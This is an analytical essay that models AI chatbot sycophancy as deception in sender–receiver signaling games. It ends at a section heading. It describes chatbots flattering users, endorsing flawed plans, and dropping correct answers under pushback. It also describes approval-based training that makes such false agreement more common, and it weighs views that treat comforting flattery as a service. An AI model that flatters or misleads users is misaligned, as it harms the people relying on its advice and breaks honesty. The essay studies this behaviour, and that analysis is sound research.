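# Receiver payoffs in signaling models of AI sycophancy: preferences or interests

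## Deception in signaling games and sycophancy in AI models

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes some fact about the world and sends a signal. The receiver, who cannot observe the fact, gets the signal and then acts. Biologists and philosophers use these games to study how signals come to carry information and when a signal counts as deceptive. The games can also model a person consulting a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce answers. Such chatbots often agree with people who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Under some formal definitions, sycophancy is deception only if the agreement leaves the person worse off, so whether it counts as deception depends on how the game defines "worse off."

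### How a signaling game works

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later built a general theory of signals on them. In the simplest version, described by Skyrms (2008) in *Signals*, nature picks a state of the world at random. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. The state and the act together determine a numerical payoff for each party. Lewis studied the case in which both parties always get the same payoff. Skyrms also considered games in which their interests diverge. Each party then needs its own table of payoffs, and the sender may gain when the receiver is wrong about the state.

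In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Don Fallis and Peter Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary animal species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and a male must choose where to mate without being able to see which type a female is. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious females in the water or on the beach, and aquatic females only in the water.

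| Sender's payoff (female) | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Amphibious | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Aquatic | 0 | 10 | 0 |

| Receiver's payoff (male) | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Amphibious | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Aquatic | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the three types are equally common, so a male who has heard nothing should give each a probability of 1/3. His expected payoff is then 3.3 on land, 6.7 in the water and 5.3 on the beach, so he should head for the water. Now suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females share one call and aquatic females have another. A male who hears the shared call can rule out the aquatic type and give the other two a probability of 1/2 each. His expected payoff is now 5 on land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach, where terrestrial and amphibious females both do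 best.

In this framework, information is such a change in probabilities. Skyrms measures the information a signal carries in favor of a state as the base-2 logarithm of the state's probability after the signal, minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability before. Martínez sets out this formula in *Deception as Cooperation*. The shared call carries about 0.58 bits in favor of "terrestrial" and the same amount in favor of "amphibious". The call has no meaning apart from the pattern of its use, so if all three types gave it, it would change no probabilities.

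### Skyrms's definition of deception

In the finished book (2010), Skyrms defines deception as a kind of misinformation. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. It is deception if senders also send it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

Requiring systematic use excludes isolated errors. The sender-benefit condition replaces the intention required by older definitions. Philosophers have traditionally held that a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, which excludes fireflies and butterflies. Fallis and Lewis explain that benefit can replace intention because natural selection or learning tends to preserve a misleading signal that benefits its sender, so the receiver's error is not accidental.

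Biologists are reluctant to say that an animal's call makes a definite false statement, and Birch (2019) argues in *Altruistic Deception* that they require harm to the receiver instead. Some such limit is necessary, because a great deal of helpful signaling counts as misinformation on Skyrms's test. A sender with fewer signals than there are states has to use the same signal for several states, and that signal raises the probability of states that don't obtain. Skyrms thought the harm clause mattered little, and several authors, including Fallis and Lewis, leave it out. But whether a chatbot's flattery counts as deception can depend entirely on that clause.

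Gain and loss must be measured against a baseline. Skyrms does not state one, but Fallis and Lewis find that the examples all use the full-information baseline, which is what each party would have got had the receiver known the true state for certain. When an amphibious female gives the shared call, the male takes her to the beach, and she gets 10 and he gets 8. Had he known her type, he would have gone to the water, and she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. She therefore gains 8 by the call and he loses 2. The call also raises the probability of the false state "terrestrial" from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

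Full information is a demanding baseline for the receiver. A male who meets a terrestrial female and hears no call goes to the water and gets nothing. If he hears the call he gets 8, but he still counts as having lost 2, because full information would have brought him 10. A receiver can therefore be harmed in Skyrms's sense and still be far better off than if the sender had kept quiet. Birch describes a rival baseline, the payoff from the receiver's best guess without any signal. Nicholas Shea and colleagues use this baseline to work out the content of signals. The choice of baseline matters for chatbots, since a flattering answer may be worse than a correct one but better than none.

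The baseline also gives odd results for senders. Fallis and Lewis describe a second game in which an amphibious female gets 4 by giving a call that more often comes from terrestrial females. She would have got 0 had the male known her type, so she benefits on Skyrms's test. But another call, which changes no probabilities, would have given her 12, and the misleading call gives her less than the average of the calls she makes, so it should die out. In a third game, a female gets 5 from a misleading call and would get 10 under full information. She is worse off on Skyrms's test, yet the call spreads because her only other call gives her 2. Predicting whether a misleading signal will last requires comparing its payoff with those of the other signals the sender could have sent. Martínez objects more broadly that when signals are tested one at a time, a signal can count as deceptive even if the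 overall arrangement serves both parties equally well.

### Loss of accuracy

Fallis and Lewis also disagree with Skyrms about what counts as misleading. In their example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift one. You lift the third and find nothing, so your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did when he heard the shared call. Skyrms's test classes what you saw as misinformation because it raised the probability of a false possibility, even though you have plainly learned something. More strangely, the test can class both a clue and its reversal as misleading. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and a clue raises your probability for each of the first two cups to 2/5 and lowers the third to 1/5. Both that clue and a second one that returns all three probabilities to 1/3 are misleading on Skyrms's test.

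They propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. Epistemologists disagree about how to measure accuracy, but the measures they have proposed give the same result in these cases. One of them, the Brier rule, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. For a male who meets an amphibious female, the score starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.50 when he hears the shared call. The call leaves him partly uncertain but does not mislead him, so it does not deceive him.

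If the females' habits change slightly, Fallis and Lewis do count the amphibious female's signal as deception. Suppose terrestrial females give the "terrestrial" call with probability 7/9, amphibious females give it with probability 2/9, and both give a second call otherwise. When an amphibious female gives the "terrestrial" call, the male's probabilities become (7/9, 2/9, 0). The probability he assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and his Brier score rises to 1.21. He still goes to the beach, and she gets a payoff of 10.

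The new test can fail to count as misleading a signal that most people would call deceptive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, lure its males and eat them. Once the mimicry is well established, though, the signal only indicates to a male that he faces either a mate or a mimic, which is true. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that it does not mislead him, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they offered a new account of what signals mean, on which it does. The problem does not arise when there are only two states, such as a claim being true or false, because any fall in the probability of the truth is then a loss of accuracy on every measure.

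### Sycophancy as a signal

Much of what people ask chatbots has that two-state form. A person makes a claim that is true or false, the chatbot agrees or objects, and the person then relies on the claim or checks it. Agreeing is not wrong in itself, since the person may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the chatbot endorses a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

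*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they differed widely over which behaviors qualify, especially softened criticism and a deferential tone. They gave their highest rating to a chatbot that abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one when the user pushes back. This behavior is sycophancy by nearly anyone's definition, and it fits a signaling game best.

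Training can reward such behavior. Developers ask human raters to compare answers, fit a scoring program to their choices, and train the language model to give answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if raters tend to prefer agreement to correction, false agreement scores well and training makes it more common.

The sender-benefit clause has an exact counterpart in the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze. This training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As β rises, the probability p of an answer therefore changes at the rate p × (r − average r). Skyrms models the evolution of signals with the same equation, using payoff in place of score and time in place of β. The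 score plays the same role for a chatbot's answer as fitness does for a firefly's flash. A chatbot can therefore satisfy the clause whether or not it intends anything. This is useful because, as Ye and colleagues point out, researchers usually cannot observe intent.

For human receivers, the misleading clause should track confidence instead of Skyrms's probabilities. As Birch explains, those probabilities are the objective chances of each state given the signals received, not beliefs, since bacteria signal too and have no beliefs. On that reading, a chatbot that praised every draft would mislead nobody, because its praise would carry no information. But real users may not know that it praises every draft, and their confidence rises anyway.

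By that standard, false agreement that a user believes is misleading, and training sustains it. Some researchers require nothing more to call it deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes sycophancy in a taxonomy of deception by language models because, according to Ye and colleagues, it may lead users to form false beliefs. Skyrms's definition also requires that the user be worse off for it.

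### The two jobs of a payoff

Whether the user loses depends on the receiver's payoffs, which we use both to predict what the receiver will do and to measure harm. The male goes to the beach because 8 is more than 5, and evolution or learning has shaped him to respond that way. His loss of 2 comes from the same payoffs.

In biology, payoffs can both explain a receiver's behavior and measure harm to it, because they stand for fitness, roughly an animal's prospects of surviving and reproducing. Differences in fitness explain why a response spreads through a population. When biologists require that a deceived receiver be harmed, Birch takes them to mean that it loses fitness. An animal's urges can fail to serve its fitness for a while, but selection keeps correcting the mismatch.

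Satisfaction, meaning how pleased a person is with a chatbot's answer when they get it, largely predicts how they respond to it. The response is a less reliable guide to the person's interests, or welfare, meaning what makes their life go better or worse whether or not they notice. A job applicant who is told that a cover letter is perfect may give the answer a thumbs-up, come back the next day, and send the letter with its mistakes still in it. The rejection comes weeks later, if at all, and the applicant may never connect it with the chatbot. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, makes the same distinction when it describes answers that win approval but conflict with "the user's long-run interests".

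In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to using a single preference ranking both to represent a person's welfare and to describe their choices. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). For a flattered user it often cannot, so the modeler has to choose whether the receiver's payoffs measure satisfaction or welfare. If they measure satisfaction, the applicant has lost nothing and there is no deception under Skyrms's definition, but if they measure welfare, there may well be.

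### Four receivers who might want to be misled

At least four kinds of people reward flattery, and the game treats them differently. Saying that they all want it, and so nobody has wronged them, therefore doesn't settle whether receiver payoffs should represent preferences or interests.

Some users may know that an answer is false and still reward it. An amateur novelist who is sure the manuscript is bad may enjoy the praise and press thumbs-up. The praise does not change the novelist's belief, so it misleads no one in that conversation and fails the test for deception, whether or not it does harm. Any harm falls on other people, since the rating may help train a chatbot that they will believe.

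Other raters cannot tell that the answer they prefer is wrong. A rater who misremembers a historical date prefers the answer that repeats the mistake, because it looks correct. This person wants the truth, but the recorded rating is identical to the novelist's. A rating is a stated preference, a sign of what someone wants, and it does not show whether they knew what they were choosing. How many raters are of each kind is an empirical question.

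A third sort of person would rather not find out. The owner of a failing café asks, "We'll be fine by summer, won't we?" and hopes for a yes. False reassurance misleads the owner by raising their confidence, but the owner may be glad of it. An ordinary signaling game cannot represent this preference, because its payoffs depend only on the state and the act. Representing it requires a belief-based payoff, which also depends on what the receiver believes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come close to identifying this kind of user when they label test messages by "user openness", meaning whether the user signals that disagreement would be welcome. But the label describes the message, and a person who sounds closed to disagreement may still want to know the truth.

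Finally, some people ask in advance for encouragement, like a runner the night before a marathon. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tested a similar request by instructing models to be an assistant that "wants to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback". Every family of models it tested shifted toward answers that put a high weight on seeming kind and a low weight on being informative. In that study the experimenters gave the instruction. When the runner gives it, the runner knows that the praise will follow whatever the truth is, so the praise carries no more information than a call that all three types of female give. It can still mislead a runner who forgets having asked.

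## One flattering answer scored with two sets of payoffs

A small game shows how much depends on whether the user's payoffs measure satisfaction or welfare. In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether their plan, say for an online shop, is any good. The payoffs are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### The game

The plan is either sound or flawed, and the user initially thinks these are equally likely. The chatbot can tell which it is. It always agrees with a sound plan. When the plan is flawed, it agrees half the time and points out the flaw the other half. The user then either proceeds with the plan unchanged or revises it first.

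The sender gets 10 if the user proceeds and 2 if the user revises, whether or not the plan is good. These payoffs represent the answer's training score, assuming that the users who proceed are the ones who liked the answer. For now, the user's payoffs measure welfare.

| | Sender: proceed | Sender: revise | User's welfare: proceed | User's welfare: revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
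| Flawed plan | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Launching a flawed shop loses the user's savings, while fixing it first preserves most of the value. Changing a sound plan wastes time and may spoil it.

Without an answer from the chatbot, the user expects a payoff of 5 from proceeding and 6 from revising, and so revises. The chatbot agrees in three cases out of four, and two-thirds of those agreements concern sound plans, so a user who hears agreement should raise the probability they give to the plan being sound from 1/2 to 2/3. Proceeding then has an average payoff of 6.7 and revising 5.3, so the user proceeds. If the chatbot points out a flaw, the user knows that the plan is flawed, revises it and gets 8.

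### Scored by welfare

If the plan is flawed and the chatbot agrees with it anyway, the user's credence that the plan is flawed falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and their Brier score rises from 0.50 to 0.89, so the agreement is misleading.

With full information, the user would have known about the flaw and revised the plan, giving the chatbot a payoff of 2 and the user 8. Instead, the chatbot gets 10 and the user gets 0, a gain of 8 for the chatbot and a loss of 8 for the user. Since the chatbot does this regularly, its agreement is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. The same words about a sound plan are not deceptive, because they move the user's beliefs toward the truth and the user gets the same 10 they would have had with full information.

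The verdict also holds under two objections to Skyrms's baseline. If the baseline is instead the payoff from the receiver's best guess with no signal, the user still loses 8, because a user with no signal would also have revised the plan. Fallis and Lewis worry that some signals pass Skyrms's test but ought to die out. That worry does not apply here, because agreeing with a flawed plan earns the sender 10, against an average of 6 for its answers to flawed plans, so training would make such agreement more common.

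### When the user stops listening

Flattery stops working if it becomes much more common. Let q be the share of flawed plans that the chatbot praises. A user who knows q and hears agreement has a credence of c = 1/(1 + q) that the plan is sound. Proceeding beats revising when 10c > 4c + 8(1 − c), which means c > 4/7, or q < 3/4. If the chatbot praises more than three-quarters of flawed plans, the user ignores it and revises every time, and the sender always gets 2.

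Below that limit, knowing about the flattery does not protect the user from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows the same result in its main example, where a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. The judge starts with a probability of guilt of 0.3 and wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates guilty defendants and also incriminates three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows these rates and still convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as are guilty, because incriminating evidence raises the probability of guilt to one half, where the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

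The chatbot's best rate is the corresponding point, q = 3/4. At that rate the sender averages 9, compared with 6 for an honest chatbot. The user averages 6, the same as with no chatbot, so the sender captures the whole value of the advice.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result requires a sender who fixes the procedure in advance and cannot alter or hide what it produces. A trained chatbot is roughly in that position, since its habits are set before any particular user arrives. A sender free to choose afresh in each case would always want this user to proceed, so it would always agree and would soon have no influence. Communication is usually expected to fail in this way when interests diverge. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, tested that expectation by simulating evolution in 15,000 random games with three states. They scored each game from 0 to 1 by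 how similarly sender and receiver rank the possible acts. Communication almost never evolved at 0 and nearly always did at 1, with a steady rise between. The shop game would score 1/2, because the two parties agree about sound plans and disagree about flawed ones.

A real user would have to work out q from experience, which can take a while. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users discussing a yes-or-no question with a chatbot over 100 rounds. In some share of the rounds, the chatbot gave whatever reply would best support the opinion the user had just voiced, true or not. In the rest, it reported a randomly chosen fact. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of the wrong answer. Users who suspected flattery and inferred its rate as they went became sure of the wrong answer more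 often than with an impartial chatbot when the share was between 10% and 50%. From 60% up, this became less common because they soon noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. When every reply was flattering, half of the users who suspected nothing ended up sure of the wrong answer.

### Scored by satisfaction

In the second set of payoffs, the plan, the signal and the user's act stay the same, and only what the user's payoffs measure changes. They now measure satisfaction, which is 9 times the user's credence that the plan is sound. A user who is certain the plan is sound gets 9, a user with a credence of 2/3 gets 6, and a user who knows about the flaw gets 0.

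The user with the flawed plan who hears agreement now gets 6, instead of the 0 they would get under full information. Because being misled benefits them, the agreement doesn't meet the receiver-harm condition in Skyrms's definition and so isn't deception, although the user launches the same shop and loses the same savings.

A modeler might count both welfare and satisfaction, with a weight of w on welfare and 1 − w on satisfaction. Misleading the user then changes their payoff by −8w + 6(1 − w), which simplifies to 6 − 14w. This is negative, and the agreement deceptive, only when w is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) use the same kind of weighted mixture to study how a well-meaning adviser should inform someone whose beliefs affect their happiness.

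The weight at which the verdict flips depends on the baseline and on how much the user trusts the chatbot. With no signal, the user would have a credence of 1/2 and a satisfaction of 4.5. Against that baseline, flattery adds only 1.5, and the verdict flips at a weight of 3/19, about 0.16. If the user believes that the chatbot is always honest, agreement raises their credence to 1 and their satisfaction to 9, and the verdict flips at 9/17, about 0.53.

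If welfare and satisfaction have equal weight, the wary user with a flawed plan loses 1 when the chatbot agrees, while the trusting user gains 0.5. The chatbot therefore counts as having deceived the wary user but not the trusting one, who believed it completely. Any modeler who gives satisfaction a large weight has to accept that flattery can stop counting as deception when it becomes more convincing.

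Watching whether the user proceeds with the plan or revises it would not help to settle the weight w. Satisfaction in this game depends on the user's credence and is the same for either act, so for any w above zero, the user proceeds when their credence passes 4/7. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* argues more generally that when beliefs affect utility, a utility function built in the standard way from people's choices cannot determine how much a policymaker should tell a poorly informed citizen. At w = 0, the payoffs make flattery harmless, but they no longer predict or explain what the user does, because a user who cares only about satisfaction has no reason to prefer either act. The sender's gain of 8 then rests on an assumption that pleased users proceed.

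### Why the ordinary table cannot hold satisfaction

Satisfaction entered the shop game as a belief-based payoff, which an ordinary signaling game cannot include. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes games that can. In one example, a traveler tips a taxi driver exactly what she thinks he expects, because she would feel guilty giving less. Her best tip depends on her belief about his expectation, which payoffs based only on tips and cash would leave out.

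Suppose a modeler uses a single set of payoffs based on how pleased the user is. A flattered user with a flawed plan proceeds and is pleased, so "flawed, proceed" gets 9. A user who hears about the flaw revises and is disappointed, so "flawed, revise" gets 3. Flattery no longer seems to harm the user. But the full-information baseline must be recalculated with these payoffs, and a user who knows the plan is flawed now proceeds anyway, because 9 is more than 3. The user gets 9 and the sender gets 10 under both full information and flattery. The new payoffs remove the harm to the user, as the modeler wanted, but they also remove the sender's benefit from flattery.

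The new table describes someone who would launch a shop even knowing it would fail, because they enjoy launching it. The café owner who hopes to hear that business will be fine by summer is different, because the owner's pleasure depends on not knowing the truth.

No other choice of numbers would do better. In an ordinary table, payoffs depend only on the state and the act. A receiver who knows the state picks the best act for it, so a misled receiver can at best match the full-information baseline. The table therefore can't represent someone who would rather be misled, because their payoff would have to be higher when misled than when informed. With payoffs defined this way, the harm clause presumes that a receiver may be no worse off when misled but never better off.

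A halfway option is to make payoffs depend on the state, the message and the act together, as Martínez notes some related games do. That would fit the novelist who enjoys praise for a bad manuscript without believing it, since the pleasure comes from the words. It would not represent a wish to be misled, because that wish is about one's own beliefs.

### Scoring the whole strategy

So far the question has been whether one answer about one flawed plan harmed one user. Martínez's objection to testing signals one at a time suggests scoring the chatbot's whole habit of answering, averaged over sound and flawed plans. The score depends on whether the user knows the habit or trusts every answer.

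| Chatbot's habit | Knowing user: welfare | Knowing user: satisfaction | Trusting user: welfare | Trusting user: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises no flawed plans | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Praises half of flawed plans | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Praises all flawed plans | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 |
| No chatbot | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The knowing user's average satisfaction is 4.5 in every row. Flattery gives them 6 instead of 0 in the quarter of cases where the chatbot praises a flawed plan, which adds 1.5 to the average. But praise for a sound plan gives them only 6, compared with 9 from an honest chatbot. Sound plans make up half the cases, so this subtracts 1.5. Flattery therefore shifts satisfaction from users with sound plans to users with flawed ones without increasing the total.

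No flattering strategy could do better, because the beliefs of someone who updates correctly must average out to the belief they started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction on the beliefs a sender can induce in a rational receiver. If the receiver's satisfaction is proportional to their credence, its average is fixed too.

The knowing user's welfare falls from 9 to 7. In the weighted mixture, the whole strategy lowers this user's payoff by 2w compared with honesty. That is a loss for any w above zero, so the flip point of 3/7 disappears. Even a modeler who thinks satisfaction is nearly everything, and who would not call the single answer deceptive, has to concede that the strategy leaves the user worse off.

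The user still does better with the flatterer than with no chatbot, getting a payoff of 7 instead of 6. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a measurably sycophantic chatbot made people more accurate than they were with no chatbot.

If the chatbot praises half of flawed plans, the trusting user's satisfaction rises by 2.25 and their welfare falls by 2. The flip point for the whole strategy is 9/17, the same as for the single answer, because the flattery doesn't reduce this user's pleasure in honest praise. A chatbot that praises every plan gives the trusting user the highest satisfaction in the table and the lowest welfare, lower than if they had never asked.

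Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze a user who makes the same mistake. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it. The user reasons correctly except for treating these examples as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis is the same before and after the chatbot's reply, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis they started with. In the terms of the shop game, satisfaction can climb for as long as the conversation lasts without any gain in accuracy.

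Whether to score a single answer or the average over many depends on the question. The average matters to developers, who choose a chatbot's habits rather than its individual answers, and it should matter to a person deciding whether to keep using the chatbot. But an average lets one person's gain offset another's loss. Most people will not bring the chatbot plans for hundreds of shops, and someone who loses their savings on one flawed plan gets little from flattery being neutral across the population. Skyrms's definition concerns a particular signal sent in a particular state, so the single-answer score is the relevant one there.

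### When a knowing user gains

The tie at 4.5 came from making satisfaction proportional to credence. But someone may care a great deal about having some hope and much less about turning hope into certainty. If satisfaction is instead 9 times the square root of credence, it is still 0 for a plan the user knows to be flawed and 9 for one they know to be sound, while a credence of 2/3 now gives 7.3 rather than 6.

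A user who fully understands the chatbot's habits is still more pleased with it than with an honest one. An honest chatbot gives this user an average payoff of 4.5, while one that praises half of flawed plans gives about 5.5. The flattery adds 7.3 in the quarter of cases where it praises a flawed plan, and makes honest praise worth 1.7 less in the half of cases where the plan is good.

When the knowing user hears the flatterer agree, their credence that the plan is sound is 2/3. An honest chatbot would have made them certain that the plan was sound two times in three, and certain that it was flawed one time in three. The user prefers the flatterer if the satisfaction of being two-thirds sure is greater than two-thirds of the satisfaction of being certain of success plus one-third of the satisfaction of being certain of failure. On a graph of satisfaction against credence, this means that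 the curve at 2/3 lies above the straight line joining its two ends.

For that to hold at every starting credence and every rate of flattery, the curve must be concave, meaning that it bends downward throughout. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove more generally that, with the act held fixed, a person always weakly prefers less information if and only if their payoff is concave in their beliefs. If the curve is a straight line, they are indifferent, and if it is convex (bends upward), they prefer more information. If satisfaction is 9 times the square of credence, for instance, the knowing user averages 3 with the flatterer and still averages 4.5 with the honest chatbot.

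Holding the act fixed matters because information can also help people choose a better act. Lipnowski and Mathevet imagine a speaker who could learn, minutes before a talk, whether the slides contain embarrassing typos. Without a laptop, the speaker may prefer not to know, since the news would only be a distraction, but with one the speaker can fix the typos and wants to be told. The shop owner is like the speaker with a laptop, because a flawed plan can be revised. With the square-root curve, flattery raises the knowing user's average satisfaction by about 1 and lowers their average welfare by 2, so it is a net loss to them unless welfare has a weight below about 0.34.

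Even a user who cares only about satisfaction, and whose satisfaction curve is concave, has no particular reason to want flattery. This user averages 6.4 in satisfaction with no chatbot, which is better than with either the flatterer or the honest chatbot. A harsh chatbot, which criticizes every flawed plan and half of the sound ones, also beats the flatterer, averaging about 6.1 in satisfaction and 7.5 in welfare. Its praise is rare but conclusive, and its criticism leaves the user with a credence of 1/3 that the plan is sound.

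*Information Greenhouse* (2024), a paper on how to inform people who avoid medical tests, compares the same two patterns of belief, one that can confirm good news and one that can confirm bad news. It notes that people's real attitudes to information are too complicated for a curve that is concave throughout. Still, a concave curve is enough to show that disliking full information is different from liking flattery. The harsh chatbot would earn its sender an average of 4 and the flatterer would earn 8, so training on these payoffs would produce the flatterer even for users who would be happier with the harsh one.

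## The view that payoffs should follow what the receiver prefers

In game theory, a player's payoffs normally represent the player's preferences, so an outcome gets a higher number than another if the player would choose it. Researchers who study signaling do the same when they measure common interest by how similarly the sender and receiver rank the possible acts, as Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) did. According to Fumagalli's *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), welfare economists commonly infer people's preferences from their choices and then treat the satisfaction of those preferences as the standard of welfare. If these economists are right, a modeler who knows what the receiver prefers can measure harm without separately asking how the receiver's life is going.

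### Prediction and paternalism

To predict what the receiver will do, a modeler needs to know how the receiver ranks the outcomes. Suppose the user in the shop game is impatient and gets 2 extra points from opening this season, whether or not the plan is sound. This user proceeds if their credence that the plan is sound is above 3/7, while the original user's threshold is 4/7. With no advice and a credence of 1/2, the impatient user opens the shop and the original user revises the plan. A modeler who leaves the impatience out of the payoffs because they think it foolish will wrongly predict that the impatient user revises the plan.

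Welfare is also hard for outsiders to observe. A chatbot's developers see a thumbs-up and perhaps a return visit, but not the shop's accounts two years later, and even those would not show whether the user was glad to have tried.

Overriding a competent adult's choice on such thin evidence looks like paternalism. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden defends his 2018 book, which attacked this kind of paternalism. His main target is the behavioral economics of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who hold that people often choose badly because they lack information, attention or self-control, and that policy should guide them toward what they would have chosen without those failings. Sugden replies that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser inside an error-prone psychology, and that nobody has explained how such an agent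 would reason. He also argues that people's views of what matters in life change with the context, as their choices do, so removing the errors would not reveal a settled set of preferences.

Sugden puts opportunity before welfare, in the sense that he would rather give people a wide range of options and let each person judge their own benefit. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30, when you can see that a larger pension is better without knowing whether at 80 you will want a world cruise or a bequest for stray dogs. He is an ally of the preference view but does not quite hold it, since he does not think preferences are stable enough to serve as a standard either. Payoffs that counted only options would miss the harm that flattery does to the shop user. The user could still proceed or revise, but the option of fixing the flaw is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it.

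### Comforting beliefs as goods

Some economists think that preferring a false answer to a true one need not be a mistake. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, propose treating beliefs as ordinary goods and assets, which people consume, invest in and produce. Hope feels better than dread, and confidence can help someone persevere with a long project. People therefore trade some accuracy for comfort, usually without noticing. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. Poor reasoning does not explain all of this. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were more likely than others to explain away evidence on charged subjects such as gun control. An outsider therefore can't assume that every comforting belief is a careless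 mistake.

Kőszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, puts such a belief into the payoffs. A person chooses between a safe option that pays 0 and an ambitious one, such as opening a record shop, that pays 1 or loses 1 depending partly on ability. The payoff in each period is x + ku, where x is the money, u is 1 if the person believes the ambitious option makes financial sense for them and 0 if not, and k is how much they care about believing it. The person draws correct conclusions from the evidence but can stop gathering it at any time. People with a low opinion of their ability keep looking, while those with a high opinion may stop, so too many end up believing they should be ambitious, although nobody has lied to them.

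In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker explain why a little optimism can make people better off. They study people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Slightly overestimating your prospects adds to this enjoyment roughly in proportion to the error. Your choice stays close to the best one, so the loss from acting on the error grows only with its square. Suppose an error of size b adds b in pleasure and subtracts 5b² through worse decisions. An error of 0.1 then adds 0.1 and subtracts 0.05, and any overestimate smaller than 0.2 leaves you better off than no error.

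On this account, a chatbot that reassures a worried user provides something the user values, as a film or a dessert does. Both the sender and the receiver gain, so the receiver-harm clause is not met and sycophancy counts as a service. If a particular user would have preferred the truth, the chatbot has misjudged that user's tastes.

The economic models support less than this. Brunnermeier and Parker count both the outcome and the pleasure of looking forward to it, and they weight the two equally in their investment example. With those weights, a user who fully trusts the chatbot's praise for a flawed plan looks forward to 10 and gets 0, an average of 5. A user who hears about the flaw looks forward to 8 and gets 8. This pleasure differs from the satisfaction scored earlier, which was closer to Kőszegi's pride in one's own ability. A user who learns about the flaw loses the pride but can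 fix the plan and look forward to a working shop. The argument about small errors doesn't support flattery here either. The shop user has only two acts to choose from, so even a small shift in belief can cause a large loss if it changes the choice.

Brunnermeier and Parker also suggest that people think harder, and so become more realistic, when a mistake would hurt them more. Training on approval does not make a chatbot more realistic when the stakes are higher unless the raters mark down risky praise. People can deceive themselves too much even without a flatterer, and Bénabou and Tirole warn that this may end in "a form of self-trap".

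Trying to comfort a receiver can also distort advice, even when the sender wants only what is best for the receiver. Kőszegi's *Emotional Agency* models such a sender, for example a doctor advising a patient with cancer. The doctor knows how serious the illness is and recommends either aggressive treatment, which suits patients with a reasonable hope of survival, or palliative care. Doctor and patient share the same payoff, which combines the patient's physical health with the patient's feelings about the future. To give hope, the doctor sometimes recommends aggressive treatment when it is medically wrong. Patients who understand this give the recommendation less weight, and some also get the wrong care.

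The more feelings count in the payoff, the worse patients do on average, both physically and emotionally. In the shop game, flattery left the knowing user's average satisfaction unchanged, but here it reduces the patient's average comfort, because the patient's hopes depend on health and the distorted advice makes health worse. Kőszegi argues that both parties may do better if the doctor publicly commits to a rule for what to recommend. Duraj and He, in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, study a receiver who feels each further piece of good or bad news less strongly and dislikes bad news no more than they enjoy good news. A benevolent sender who reports to this receiver over several periods conveys essentially nothing.

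Both results require a receiver who knows the sender may be trying to comfort them and discounts the message accordingly. A patient who takes every recommendation at face value may well feel better for it, and Kőszegi leaves that case open.

### Ratings, choices, statements and second thoughts

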